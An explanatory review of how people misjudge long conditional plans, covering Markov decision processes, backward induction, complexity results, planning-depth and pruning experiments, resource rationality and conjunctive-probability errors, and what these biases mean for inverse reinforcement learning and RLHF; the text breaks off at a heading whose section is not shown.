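# Human Errors in Judging Long Conditional Plans and What They Mean for Learning Human Preferences

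## What is a conditional plan, and what does judging one require?

A conditional plan specifies what to do at each step, depending on how the earlier steps turn out. An example is "Try the tablets for six weeks, and operate if they fail." Computer scientists usually call such a plan a policy. To judge one, a person has to weigh every course that events might take under it, and people do this poorly when the plan is long. Their mistakes have become a concern in artificial intelligence because many AI systems learn what people want from their choices and ratings, and a system that mistakes a planning error for a preference learns the wrong preference.

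A small example shows what the weighing involves. A baker wants to sell cakes at a summer fair. She applies to the council for a pitch and puts her chance of getting one at 0.7. If she gets it, she runs a stall. With probability 0.8 the weather holds and the day is worth 100 to her, on a scale where a wasted day is worth 0. If the council refuses, she offers the cakes to a café, which takes them half the time, and a sale there is worth 40. Events can take four courses:

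| Course of events | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch, good weather | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 100 | 56 |
| Pitch, rain | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| No pitch, café buys | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 40 | 6 |
| No pitch, café declines | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 62. This is the plan's expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

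Branching often makes a plan better than any fixed list of steps. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) illustrates this with a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat works half the time, and building the castle then succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Digging twice and then building, whether or not there is a moat, succeeds with probability 0.4375. Digging only until there is a moat, up to three times, and then building succeeds with probability 0.46875 and takes 1.75 digs on average instead of 2. But the branching plan has more possible courses of events to think through.

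### States, actions and working backward

The standard formal description of such problems is the Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) set out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as "pitch refused, cakes unsold". An *action* is something the person can do in that state. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the immediate value of taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include any history that matters.

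The value function gives the expected utility of following a plan π from a given state with t steps left:

V(π, t, s) = R(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(π, t−1, s′)

The sum runs over all states s′ that might come next. The value of a state is the reward for the next action plus the average value of the states that action might lead to. Kaelbling and colleagues also multiply this average by a discount factor between 0 and 1; it is 1 in the baker's example.

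So far the baker has had no decisions to make. Now suppose that if she gets a pitch, she could also sell it to another trader for a sure 60, and if she is refused one, she could freeze the cakes, which is worth a sure 15. Before any of this happens, a neighbour offers to buy the whole batch for a party. Accepting is worth a sure 58, but she would have to give up the fair.

Backward induction finds the best plan by starting with the last decisions. With a pitch, the stall is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 and selling the pitch 60, so she should run the stall. After a refusal, the café is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20 and freezing 15, so she should try the café. The numbers 80 and 20 now stand in for everything that comes after the council's answer. Applying is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, against 58 for the neighbour's order, and she should apply. In general, the best value with t steps left is

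V*(t, s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · V*(t−1, s′) ]

The fair is worth only 4 more than selling to the neighbour, and the branch that follows a refusal contributes 6 of the fair's 62. If she counted a refusal as worth nothing, leaving out both the café and the freezer, she would value the fair at 56 and sell to the neighbour.

Unlike the baker, people often don't know what state they are in. Their plan then has to branch on what they observe, and they have to keep track of how likely each state is. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares, one of which is a goal that it can recognise. It starts in one of the other three, each equally likely, and its moves fail one time in ten. If it moves east twice without seeing the goal, the probability that it is in the easternmost square rises from 0.33 to 0.45 after the first move and to 0.74 after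 the second. Someone judging such a plan must update these probabilities along every branch, in addition to doing the averaging.

### Judging one plan and choosing among all of them

Judging a complete plan, as in the table at the start, is a different task from choosing one by backward induction, and the work they require grows at very different rates.

If every action has M possible outcomes and the plan runs for N steps, there are M^N paths to weigh. The plan must name an action at the start, at each of the M situations that may follow, at each of the M² after that, and so on, which makes (M^N − 1)/(M − 1) decision points. With K actions available at each of them, the number of different plans is

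K^((M^N − 1)/(M − 1))

Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007) give this count in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, where several agents act together without sharing what they see and each needs a plan of this kind. The number of steps sits in an exponent of an exponent. With two actions and two outcomes the figures are:

| Steps | Decision points | Paths through one plan | Possible plans |
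|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 2,147,483,648 |

Uncertainty about the results of actions greatly increases the number of possible plans. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) count K^N sequences for N decisions with K options each, which is 32 for five decisions with two options each. These are all the candidate plans when every action has a certain result. If each action can have two results, there are 2.1 billion candidates.

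Backward induction finds the best plan without examining every plan. In the five-step tree, it compares two actions at each of the 31 decision points, which takes 62 small averages. It needs fewer if some histories are equivalent. For example, if only the number of successes so far matters, and not their order, there is one situation at the first step, two at the second and five at the fifth, for a total of 15 instead of 31. But a planner who merges histories that differ in a way that matters later will misjudge the plan. Without merging, the number of decision points still roughly doubles with each added step.

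Real situations also contain far more states than any worked example. Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, supposes that 300 yes-or-no facts bear on what an agent should do. A complete optimal plan would then have to cover 2^300 states, or about 10^90, which is twelve orders of magnitude more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Pollock adds that a good plan must do more than reach its goal, because side effects also count and the goal's worth can depend on how it is reached. For example, if a friend offers you a dish of vanilla ice cream on condition that you eat a dill pickle first, eating the pickle to get the ice cream is a poor plan even though it achieves its goal.

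### How hard the problem is in theory

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem, in the worst case. Problems in P, usually called "tractable", take time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. For problems in NP, anyone can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take much longer. PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether most ways of filling in the variables of a logical formula make it true. NP^PP contains problems where even checking a proposed solution means answering a PP question. PSPACE limits memory, but not time, to a fixed power of the size, and EXP allows exponential time. Each class includes the ones before it, and a problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest there.

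In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that finding an optimal policy is P-complete when the planner always sees the state, PSPACE-complete when it sees the state only partly, and NP-complete when it observes nothing.

Littman and colleagues asked separately how hard it is to evaluate a given plan and to find a good one. They scored plans by the probability of reaching a goal, which is expected utility with a value of 1 for the goal and 0 for everything else. They also distinguished problems that list every state from problems that describe states compactly by the values of a set of variables, as people do when they talk about a situation. The table gives their results for fully observed problems, and its first two rows cover plans without loops.

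| Task | States listed one by one | States described by variables |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a given plan | PL-complete (within P) | PP-complete |
| Find a good plan of limited size | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Find a good plan of any size | P-complete | EXP-complete |

In the compact descriptions, evaluating a given plan is at least as hard as any problem in NP. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* reports the same two classes for small policies under partial observation, PP for evaluating a policy and NP^PP for searching for one.

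The middle row of the first column shows that limiting a plan's size makes the search harder, which may seem odd. Without a limit, a plan can treat every state separately, so backward induction applies. A short plan has to treat many different situations alike, and someone must work out which ones can share an instruction with the least loss. People need plans they can remember and explain, so their problem is closer to the middle row than to the bottom one.

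Such theorems describe how the work grows over a whole family of problems, including the hardest ones, and imply nothing about a particular plan with five steps. A person with pencil and paper could weigh its 32 paths in a few minutes, so if people misjudge plans of that length, the explanation has to be psychological. The hardness is also partly unproven. Littman and colleagues note that only EXP-complete problems are provably outside P; the other classes might equal P, though few researchers believe it. Finally, the theorems concern exact answers, but one can estimate a plan's value by imagining it played out many times, with chance events drawn at random, and averaging the results. The outcomes of the baker's plan have a standard deviation of about 45, so 500 imagined runs give an estimate with a standard error of 2, which is roughly enough to tell 62 from 58. Ten runs give a standard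 error of 14, which is too large to tell them apart.

The results do support the more modest conclusion that, unless the classes collapse into one another, no general method gets every long plan exactly right in a reasonable time, whether a person or a machine uses it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, for partly observed states, there is most likely no efficient way to carry out an optimal policy even after unlimited advance computation. Anyone who makes long plans is therefore using shortcuts, and those shortcuts will fail on some plans.

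### Simon's limited chooser

The economist Herbert Simon reached a similar conclusion about people long before these theorems. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows the possible outcomes of each action, can rank them all and can calculate which action is best. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations, or even could, for choices of any complexity. He proposed replacing economic man with a chooser who has limited knowledge and computing ability. He wrote of "limited" and "approximate" rationality, now usually called bounded rationality, meaning choice by an agent with limited time, memory and computing ability.

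Simon's main simplification was to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. The chooser looks through the options in turn and takes the first that is good enough. The threshold for a satisfactory outcome, which Simon called the aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. In chess, this means looking for a line that leads to a clearly won position, without checking whether another line is better. Simon tried this procedure on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 legal continuations, and the procedure cut the lines examined to fewer than 100.

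An appendix to the paper applies the two kinds of rationality to one conditional plan. The owner of a house receives offers day by day and must decide each day the lowest price to accept. The best acceptance price for today equals the expected sale price if the house does not sell today and the owner sets the best acceptance prices from tomorrow on. If there is a last day on which the house is certain to sell, the owner can find these prices by backward induction from that day, but would need to know the probabilities of offers on all the later days. Simon's realistic seller doesn't know these probabilities and doesn't calculate any. This seller picks a date and a price at which the house is sure to sell, starts with a high asking price, and adjusts it as offers come in.

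This seller may do quite well. Schwarz stresses in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which act to choose but doesn't require any calculation. Calculation takes time and effort, so habits and settled intentions can be a better way to arrive at good acts. People who don't do the sums in the baker's table are therefore not necessarily choosing badly. Judging their choices requires looking at which plans they pick and how much worse those are than the best available.

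### Learning what someone wants from what they choose

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, statements or ratings. This reverses the planning problem, in which a planner starts with a reward function and works out what to do. Inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe the task as Bayesian inference. The learner begins with a prior probability P(R) for each candidate reward function R and then observes behaviour D. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the update in its usual form:

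P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

The term P(D | R) is the probability that a person with reward function R would behave as observed. To calculate it, the learner needs a planner model, an assumption about how people turn a reward function into behaviour. The learner can't infer this model from the behaviour alone. The baker's sale to her neighbour is evidence about what she thinks of fairs only if the learner also assumes something about how she decides.

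The most common planner model is Boltzmann rationality, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces to work by Luce in 1959 and by Ziebart and colleagues in 2010. People choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q*(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available to the person in state s. Q*(s, a) is the expected utility of taking action a now and acting optimally afterward, which is what backward induction computes. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always taking the best action. Some papers, including *Showing versus Doing*, divide by a parameter λ instead of multiplying by β, so a small λ means a reliable chooser.

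This formula depends only on differences in value. With β = 0.1, the baker chooses to apply, at 62 against 58, 60% of the time. Once she has a pitch, the values are 80 and 60, and she runs the stall 88% of the time. Mistakes are random, and those that lose a lot of value are rare. For a whole sequence, the learner multiplies the probabilities of each choice, so the probability of applying and then running the stall when the pitch comes through is 0.60 × 0.88, or about 0.53.

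Suppose the learner doesn't know whether a good day at the fair is worth 100 or 80 to the baker, and starts out thinking these equally likely. If it is worth 80, applying has an expected utility of 50.8, and the formula gives a 67% probability that she will sell to the neighbour. If it is worth 100, that probability is 40%. If she does sell to the neighbour, the learner's probability for the lower value rises from 0.50 to 0.63, and after three summers of the same choice it reaches 0.82. The learner would make the same update if she liked the fair very much but forgot each time that she could still do something with the cakes after a refusal.

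Versions of the model differ in what they assume about later steps. In the formula above, the baker plans as though she will make no mistakes after the first choice. Evans and colleagues instead let their simulated agents allow for their own future noise. A baker who expects to sometimes make a mistake at the second step should value applying at 59.8 instead of 62, so even in this two-step plan, her lead over the neighbour's offer shrinks by more than half, from 4 to 1.8.

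The same formula serves for ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train an AI system to produce what human raters prefer, and the raters usually compare two outputs. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the standard assumption for a comparison between outputs x and y with rewards r(x) and r(y):

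P(rater prefers x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(x) − r(y))))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options, but the person's task is different. Someone whose behaviour the learner watches has to choose a plan, while a rater comparing two written plans has to evaluate each of them, path by path. Horter and colleagues point out that developers typically treat β as a single constant, which amounts to assuming that human error is uniform random noise. The formula also has no term for the length of a plan, so a difference of 4 yields the same 40% error rate whether it takes two steps to work out or twenty.

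## How far ahead do people plan, and what do they leave out?

Psychologists study planning mainly by giving people small games. Because the experimenters set the rewards, they know which plan is best and can see how far people fall short of it. They can't observe the planning itself, so, as Kuperwajs and colleagues explain, they usually write down several procedures that people might be following, fit each one to the recorded choices, and keep the one that predicts the choices best. This work has found several shortcuts, which people often combine.

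### Looking only a few steps ahead

The simplest shortcut is to look only a certain number of steps ahead. Suppose a player climbs a grid of discs, collecting the points on each one, and must first choose between a disc worth 16 on the left and one worth 64 on the right. The left disc leads to one worth 81, but the right disc leads to nothing worth more than 16. A player who looks one step ahead takes the 64 and ends up with 80 points, while a player who looks two steps ahead takes the 16 and ends up with 97.

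Snider, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, turned this example into an experiment. Rows of discs scrolled down a touchscreen, either slowly or three times as fast. The player touched one disc in each row, choosing between the two just above the last one touched. The size of a disc showed its value, from 1 to 81 points. Six people took part after a day of practice, including two who had co-written the paper.

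The researchers estimated how far ahead players looked by comparing them with simulated planners. Each planner looked a fixed number of rows ahead, chose the best path within that range, and followed it for a fixed number of steps before planning again. On the slow grids, players scored about as well as a planner that looked four rows ahead and replanned at every step. On the fast grids, they matched one that looked two rows ahead. They could look one row further only by sticking to each plan for several steps.

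That trade-off fits someone who checks every path within range but can do only a limited amount of work per step. Checking every path d rows deep and replanning every r steps takes about (d + 1) · 2^d / r additions per step. Looking two rows ahead and replanning at every step takes 3 × 4 = 12 additions, and each further row more than doubles the work. The players took about a second per disc, too little time to do that much arithmetic consciously, and Snider and colleagues suspect that the visual system compares many discs at once. Players also kept a steady pace through the middle of the grid and sped up once the last row came within their estimated range, which suggests a limited horizon.

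Results are similar for the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people stack discs in a set order using as few moves as they can. They waste more moves when the best solution requires looking further ahead, according to *Approximate planning in spatial search*.

Looking further ahead is not always better, though. In Snider and colleagues' grids, a planner that looked five rows ahead whenever it could would have earned 90.0% of the available points, while the best mixture of short and long looks would have earned 93.0%. Moderate rewards drew players to the edges of the grids, and the largest rewards came at the end, so a player who looked further ahead, but not to the end, could presumably choose a worse path.

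### Dropping branches that begin with a large loss

People can also save effort when planning by not thinking past an unpleasant step. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested for this habit, which they call pruning, with 46 volunteers in London. The volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two others, always the same two. Most moves gained or lost 20 pence, but one kind gained 140, and three of the twelve possible moves lost 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. After learning the map thoroughly, the volunteers had to find the most profitable sequence of two to eight moves from a random starting box.

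The researchers described pruning with a stopping probability q:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1 − q) · max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the value the person sees in making move a from place s, and the other symbols mean the same as before. With probability q, the person stops thinking after that move and counts everything afterwards as zero. If a loss of 70 opens the way to a gain of 140, the two moves together are worth 70. Someone who stops thinking after the loss half the time values them at −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0.

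A model in which people always looked ahead to the end matched 77% of the volunteers' choices. The best model matched 91%. In that model, q could be higher after a large loss than after other moves, and people learned an attraction to places that had often paid well. The estimated q was higher after large losses for 40 of the 46 volunteers.

In the group that faced losses of 140, some equally good sequence always avoided the loss, so pruning cost nothing. In the other two groups pruning lost money, yet Huys and colleagues found no difference in q between the groups and concluded that pruning is a reflex. Position in the sequence also mattered. People who faced losses of 70 would accept one to reach the gain of 140 when they had only three moves to plan, but when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain.

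A strong dislike of losses could also explain these choices. Someone who stops thinking after a loss of 100 will rate "lose 100, then gain 140" at −100, and so will someone who considers the whole sequence but feels the loss as 240. A value learner needs to distinguish the two, because a strong dislike of losses may be part of what a person wants, whereas failing to consider what follows a loss is not. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models that estimated how heavily each person weighed gains and losses. People did weigh the largest losses about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest gains. Pruning still improved the fit after the models allowed for this, while estimating these weights added nothing useful to the best pruning model.

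Snider and colleagues looked for pruning in the disc game and found none. Simulated planners that ignored small discs or treated all large ones alike matched people less well. But players in that game never had to take a large loss to reach a larger gain, and the values were visible. In the London game, people had to remember where each key led. The evidence for pruning therefore comes from people planning in their heads, through losses to later gains, which is also how they make many of their longer plans.

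### Planning a few steps, then relying on habit

A planner who stops early needs some value for the place where the thinking stops. Huys and colleagues used zero. A chess player does better by thinking three moves ahead and then counting the pieces left on the board. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, call the general method "plan-until-habit". For a plan that the person has thought through for two steps, the estimate is

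V = r₁ + r₂ + H(s)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of those steps and H(s) is the value that the person has come to expect, from experience, of the state they lead to. (The full version also counts later rewards for slightly less.)

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) ran the main experiment, which they describe in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. People learned the layout of a three-step decision tree, then went through it repeatedly while the rewards at the end kept changing. Someone who plans all the way to the end responds to the current rewards, whereas habit leads people to repeat choices that were rewarded in the past. One group had two seconds for each decision and the other had 0.7 seconds. Both groups mixed planning with habit, but the group with less time switched to habit after planning fewer steps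 ahead.

Habitual values can lead people to choose badly when circumstances change. In the London game, one move lost 20 but opened the way to the gain of 140, and people rightly made it 90% of the time when they had two or more moves left. On their last move, they could no longer reach the 140 and the other key would have earned them 20, but they still made the losing move about 40% of the time. Huys and colleagues also tested whether people used such learned values as H(s), in place of zero, at the point where they stopped thinking ahead. This change did not improve the fit, so the evidence for plan-until-habit varies across tasks.

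Sezener and colleagues went on to ask when thinking one step further is worth the time. They compared the expected gain from possibly changing one's mind with what the person could have earned in that time. Suppose one branch trails the best one by 20 points, and another step of thought would shift its estimated value up or down with a standard deviation of 30 points. That step is then worth about 4.5 points on average. If a large loss puts the branch 70 points behind, the step is worth only about 0.1. If the person could otherwise earn one point in the time each step takes, a sensible planner examines the branch in the first case and drops it in the second.

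On this account, pruning is a reasonable way to save effort and need not be a reflex. In simulations of the London game, Sezener and colleagues' planner dropped branches more often as losses grew, as people seemed to do. Huys and colleagues had already reproduced that pattern with the same stopping probabilities in every group, because a loss of 70 makes a path less unattractive to begin with than a larger loss does. Sezener and colleagues collected no new human data, and the existing choices do not clearly favour either account. An experiment that varied the stakes could help to distinguish them, since people should prune less when pruning would lose them more if they are weighing its consequences, but should keep pruning if it is a reflex.

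### Splitting a task into parts

People also divide long plans into shorter ones. With two options per move, planning three moves and then two, instead of all five at once, reduces the number of sequences to consider from 32 to 8 + 4 = 12. But the best plan for the first part may end in a poor place to start the second.

Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015), in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, found people doing this in a version of the London game. Daniel and colleagues (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time*, describe how players planned three to five moves without any instructions on how to plan. The players combined pruning with fragmentation (splitting the sequence into parts) and memoization (storing a solution and reusing it). They chose subgoals that saved nearly as much computation as any division could, but within each part they still pruned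 after large losses, which worsened their results. They also came to favour particular sequences of moves, which differed from person to person.

### Planning on a simplified picture

The shortcuts so far leave out steps or branches of a problem that the person otherwise sees in full. People may also leave things out of the problem before they start planning, as a cycling map leaves out most of what a satellite photograph shows. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a picture a construal. Someone who plans to drag a coffee table across the living room, and leaves the sofa out of the picture, will back into it. Ho and colleagues score a construal c by

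value of c = U(plan made with c) − (number of elements in c)

U measures how well the plan works in the real situation, not in the simplified one. A person should keep an element in mind if forgetting it would reduce U by more than the effort of remembering it is worth. Choosing elements by this rule is called "value-guided construal".

To test the idea, they had 161 people solve twelve on-screen mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then report how aware they had been of each obstacle. The formula predicted these reports. In a stricter test, 78 people had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just solved. Some obstacles mattered to the plan because they blocked a tempting route, though they were far from the path people took. People tended to remember these better than the irrelevant ones.

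Just looking at the maze or moving through it might also explain what people remembered, so the researchers tested two control groups. One saw the same patterns without having to plan, and the other followed a trail of crumbs along someone else's route. The formula still helped to predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for the control groups' answers. Across all nine measures, from 825 people, the formula was one of the two best single predictors among the eleven compared.

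Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good construal. Under their formula, people would have to know how each simplified plan would turn out in the full task before they could tell what is safe to ignore, but simplifying is supposed to save them that work. They must therefore rely on cues about what matters, and if the cues lead them to leave out an obstacle that matters, they will plan as though it did not exist.

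### Measuring depth, and what experts do differently

We can estimate someone's planning depth by calculating how probable their choices would be at each depth. For example, if the player choosing between 16 and 64 makes errors according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.1, the probability of choosing the 64 depends strongly on depth. A player who looks one step ahead sees that the 64 is worth 48 more and takes it 99% of the time. A player who looks two steps ahead sees 97 for the 16 and 80 for the 64, and takes the 64 only 15% of the time. Choosing the 64 is therefore more than six times as likely at depth one as at depth two. If people choose less reliably, with β = 0.02, the probabilities are 72% and 42%, so the same choice is only weak evidence that the player looks one step ahead rather than two.

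The estimate also depends on the value the model assigns to the point where the player stops thinking ahead. A one-step player who has learned that the left side usually yields another 60 points will go left and look like a two-step player. A constant stopping probability q also has exactly the same effect in the formula as caring less about later rewards. Experimenters can often dismiss the latter explanation because they set the payments, but an observer who does not know what the person wants cannot.

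Estimates of planning depth depend on the method, even with the same data. When Snider and colleagues compared total scores, they estimated that players who replanned at every step looked about four rows ahead on slow grids and two on fast ones. When they counted only the moves that matched a single simulated depth, they got 3.3 and 2.8 rows. Slowing the discs therefore added about two rows by the first method and half a row by the second. By both methods, players looked less far ahead under time pressure, and neither result supports treating "four steps" as a fixed human capacity.

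The most detailed work on planning depth uses 4-in-a-row, an extended version of noughts and crosses played on a 4-by-9 board with about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), whose work Kuperwajs and colleagues review, modelled how people play it. The model scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three tokens in a row. It then explores the most promising line, adds the opponent's likely replies, and drops weak branches. To make its mistakes resemble human ones, it ignores some patterns at random before each move and adds random error to its scores. When the researchers fitted the model to individual players, they found that experts searched deeper than novices and overlooked fewer patterns.

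In this model, depth and pattern recognition are separate, but either can produce a stronger move. Chess researchers have argued for decades over which of the two makes someone an expert. In some experiments, time pressure hurts experts more than novices, which suggests that experts rely more on search. Other studies find no difference in search. Kuperwajs and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has a step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess.

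### Are these good shortcuts?

Resource rationality is the theory that people make good use of limited thinking capacity by trading accuracy against the cost of thinking. In its general form, a planner should choose the way of thinking that maximises

expected value of the resulting choice − expected cost of the thinking

In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues tested this with a game that recorded players' planning as clicks. Players chose one of six three-step routes on a map. Each location was worth −10, −5, +5 or +10 points, all equally likely, and its value stayed hidden until the player gave up one point to click on it. In this game, the rule above becomes the expected points on the chosen route minus the number of clicks.

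Suppose the best route so far is worth 5 points, and another route totals 0 without its one hidden location. Only a +10 there would make the other route better, by 5 points, and this has a one-in-four chance. Clicking to reveal the location therefore gains 1.25 points on average and deducts 1 point, so the player should click. If the best route is already worth 10, no value at the hidden location can make the other route better, and the player should stop.

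Of the 60 people who signed up for the first experiment, the researchers kept the 51 who had followed the instructions. The resource-rational strategy predicted their clicks better than four classic search methods did, even when those methods included pruning and Simon's "good enough" rule. All the models left most of the variation between clicks unexplained, partly because many clicks were interchangeable. In the second experiment, the largest gains and losses lay either at the end of the routes or at the start, and people adapted as predicted. They made 95.0% of their first clicks at the end of the routes when the large values were there, compared with 0.3% when the large values were at the start.

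The players still fell well short of the optimum, earning about 70% of the optimal score in the first experiment and 80% in the second. The shortfall came from how they gathered information, since in more than 95% of trials they chose the best route given what they had uncovered. Of their departures from the optimal clicking strategy, 28.3% were stopping too early and only 6.3% were stopping too late. Most of the rest were clicks on the wrong location. They preferred to inspect the first step first, even where the order made no difference. After a fairly good first discovery, they often inspected other routes, although the optimal strategy was to keep exploring the promising one. Similarly, the theoretical paper *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* reports that a planner with few resources should almost always consider just one or two actions at each step and look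 as far ahead as possible.

People do, however, adapt what they think about and for how long. Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2024), in *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, gave people six puzzle pieces to rotate in their heads before choosing between two of them. People usually thought first about the pieces that looked valuable, but switched to the poor-looking ones when a bad choice was the main danger. Kuperwajs and colleagues discuss data from 12.5 million online chess games, in which players, especially stronger ones, spent longer on positions where more calculation would help.

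The theory thus does well at predicting how planning changes with the task, but less well at predicting how good the planning is. Callaway and colleagues also note that their ideal planner decides what to think about without effort, whereas a real person needs effort for that too. Outside the laboratory, moreover, there is no set penalty of one point per thought, and a researcher who can choose the penalty freely can make a wide range of behaviour look rational.

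### From games to ordinary plans

The first open question Kuperwajs and colleagues list is whether these results hold outside the laboratory. Most of the tasks are not interesting in themselves, people learn them quickly, and the data sets are small. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* adds that most studies with tree-like tasks used simple problems, often with two steps, that a person could search completely. Larger data sets from online games help with some of these problems, but games like chess have clear rules and a clear goal, which may both be missing when someone plans a career or a medical treatment.

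The studies of the London and disc games show how people look along a path, but they show less about how people weigh the branches of a conditional plan when chance decides which branch they follow. In the London game each key always led to the same place, and in the disc game touching a disc always led to that disc. Sezener and colleagues' theory also assumes that each action has only one possible result. Plans in 4-in-a-row do branch, but the branches depend on the replies of an opponent who is trying to win.

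The best-known planning experiment, the two-step task, involves chance. A first choice usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to another, and choosing from that pair may win money. The original study found that people mix planning with habit. But later work, summarised by Kuperwajs and colleagues, showed that choices that seem habitual can come from people who plan carefully but misunderstand how the task works. Since even two steps with chance events can be interpreted so differently, researchers should be cautious about inferring how far ahead people plan from their choices in longer conditional plans.

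### Which errors have a direction?

A learner with enough data can average out errors that scatter around the right choice. It cannot average out errors that push the same way each time. Most of the shortcuts above produce errors with a direction, though the direction depends on the plan:

| Shortcut | Resulting error | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping after a few steps | Undervalues plans with late benefits and overvalues plans with late costs | Consistent |
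| Pruning after a large loss | Undervalues plans that accept a loss to reach a larger gain | Consistent |
| Using habitual values | Overvalues whatever used to pay off | Consistent until habits catch up |
| Splitting into parts | Misses plans that give something up in one part to gain more in the next | Consistent for a given division |
| Reusing favourite sequences | Repeats a sequence when a better one exists | Consistent in one person, varied across people |
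| Simplifying the picture | Ignores the effects of whatever is missing | Consistent if the person keeps omitting the same thing |
| Ending the search too early | Misses better options, especially when their advantage lies in later steps | Partly consistent |
| Overlooking patterns at random, or wavering between close options | Misjudges sometimes one option and sometimes another | Scatter |

Pooling many people's choices helps correct for errors from favourite sequences, since these differ from person to person. It does little to correct for pruning, which steered most of the London volunteers away from the same profitable paths.

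## What mistakes do people make when they judge a plan with many steps?

The shortcuts described so far affect people who are still looking for a plan. Someone given a finished plan, such as a patient with a proposed course of treatment, only has to evaluate it. This still requires combining the probabilities of the steps, thinking through each branch, and predicting who will choose what later. People make mistakes in each of these tasks even when the plan fits on one page.

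### Combining probabilities

If a plan has ten independent steps and each succeeds with probability 0.9, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. People tend to guess higher. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between bets. Most chose to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The run of seven has a probability of 0.48, so the single draw was slightly better. Most also chose the single draw over a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries, with replacement, from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet had a 0.52 probability of winning.

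In both cases, people's judgments shifted towards the probability of a single draw, 0.9 or 0.1. People overestimate the chance that everything will go right and underestimate the chance that at least one thing will. The bets' chances of winning differed by only 0.02, so they show the direction of the error but not its size.

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured how much people overestimate the chance that two events will both happen. They had 29 students watch marbles come out of five boxes, then estimate the chance of drawing particular marbles from one box or from two boxes at once. The estimates for single boxes were too high by 0.03 on average, and those for pairs by 0.18. After the students had seen twice as many marbles, they ranked the pairs more accurately, but their estimates for pairs were still too high by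 0.17. In a second experiment, reminding people of the single probabilities reduced the error.

Many of the students seemed to average the two probabilities instead of multiplying them, giving more weight to the lower one:

estimate = β · (lower probability) + (1 − β) · (higher probability)

With β = 0.8, the value the researchers used, the weighted average of 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.56, while the correct answer is 0.40. An average can't fall below the lowest number in it, so averaging would cause larger errors in longer plans. Someone who averaged ten steps of 0.9 would get 0.9. Few people would probably apply the rule that literally, and Beyth-Marom found in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* that people use different strategies in different situations, but all the strategies led to estimates that were too high.

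In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, Costello and Watts (2017) propose instead that people follow probability theory, but with random noise in their judgments. If so, the students who answered least consistently should most often have rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Nilsson and colleagues found almost no correlation between inconsistency and this error. With only 29 students, though, they could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3, so their result is weak evidence against the noise explanation.

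### Imagining that everything goes smoothly

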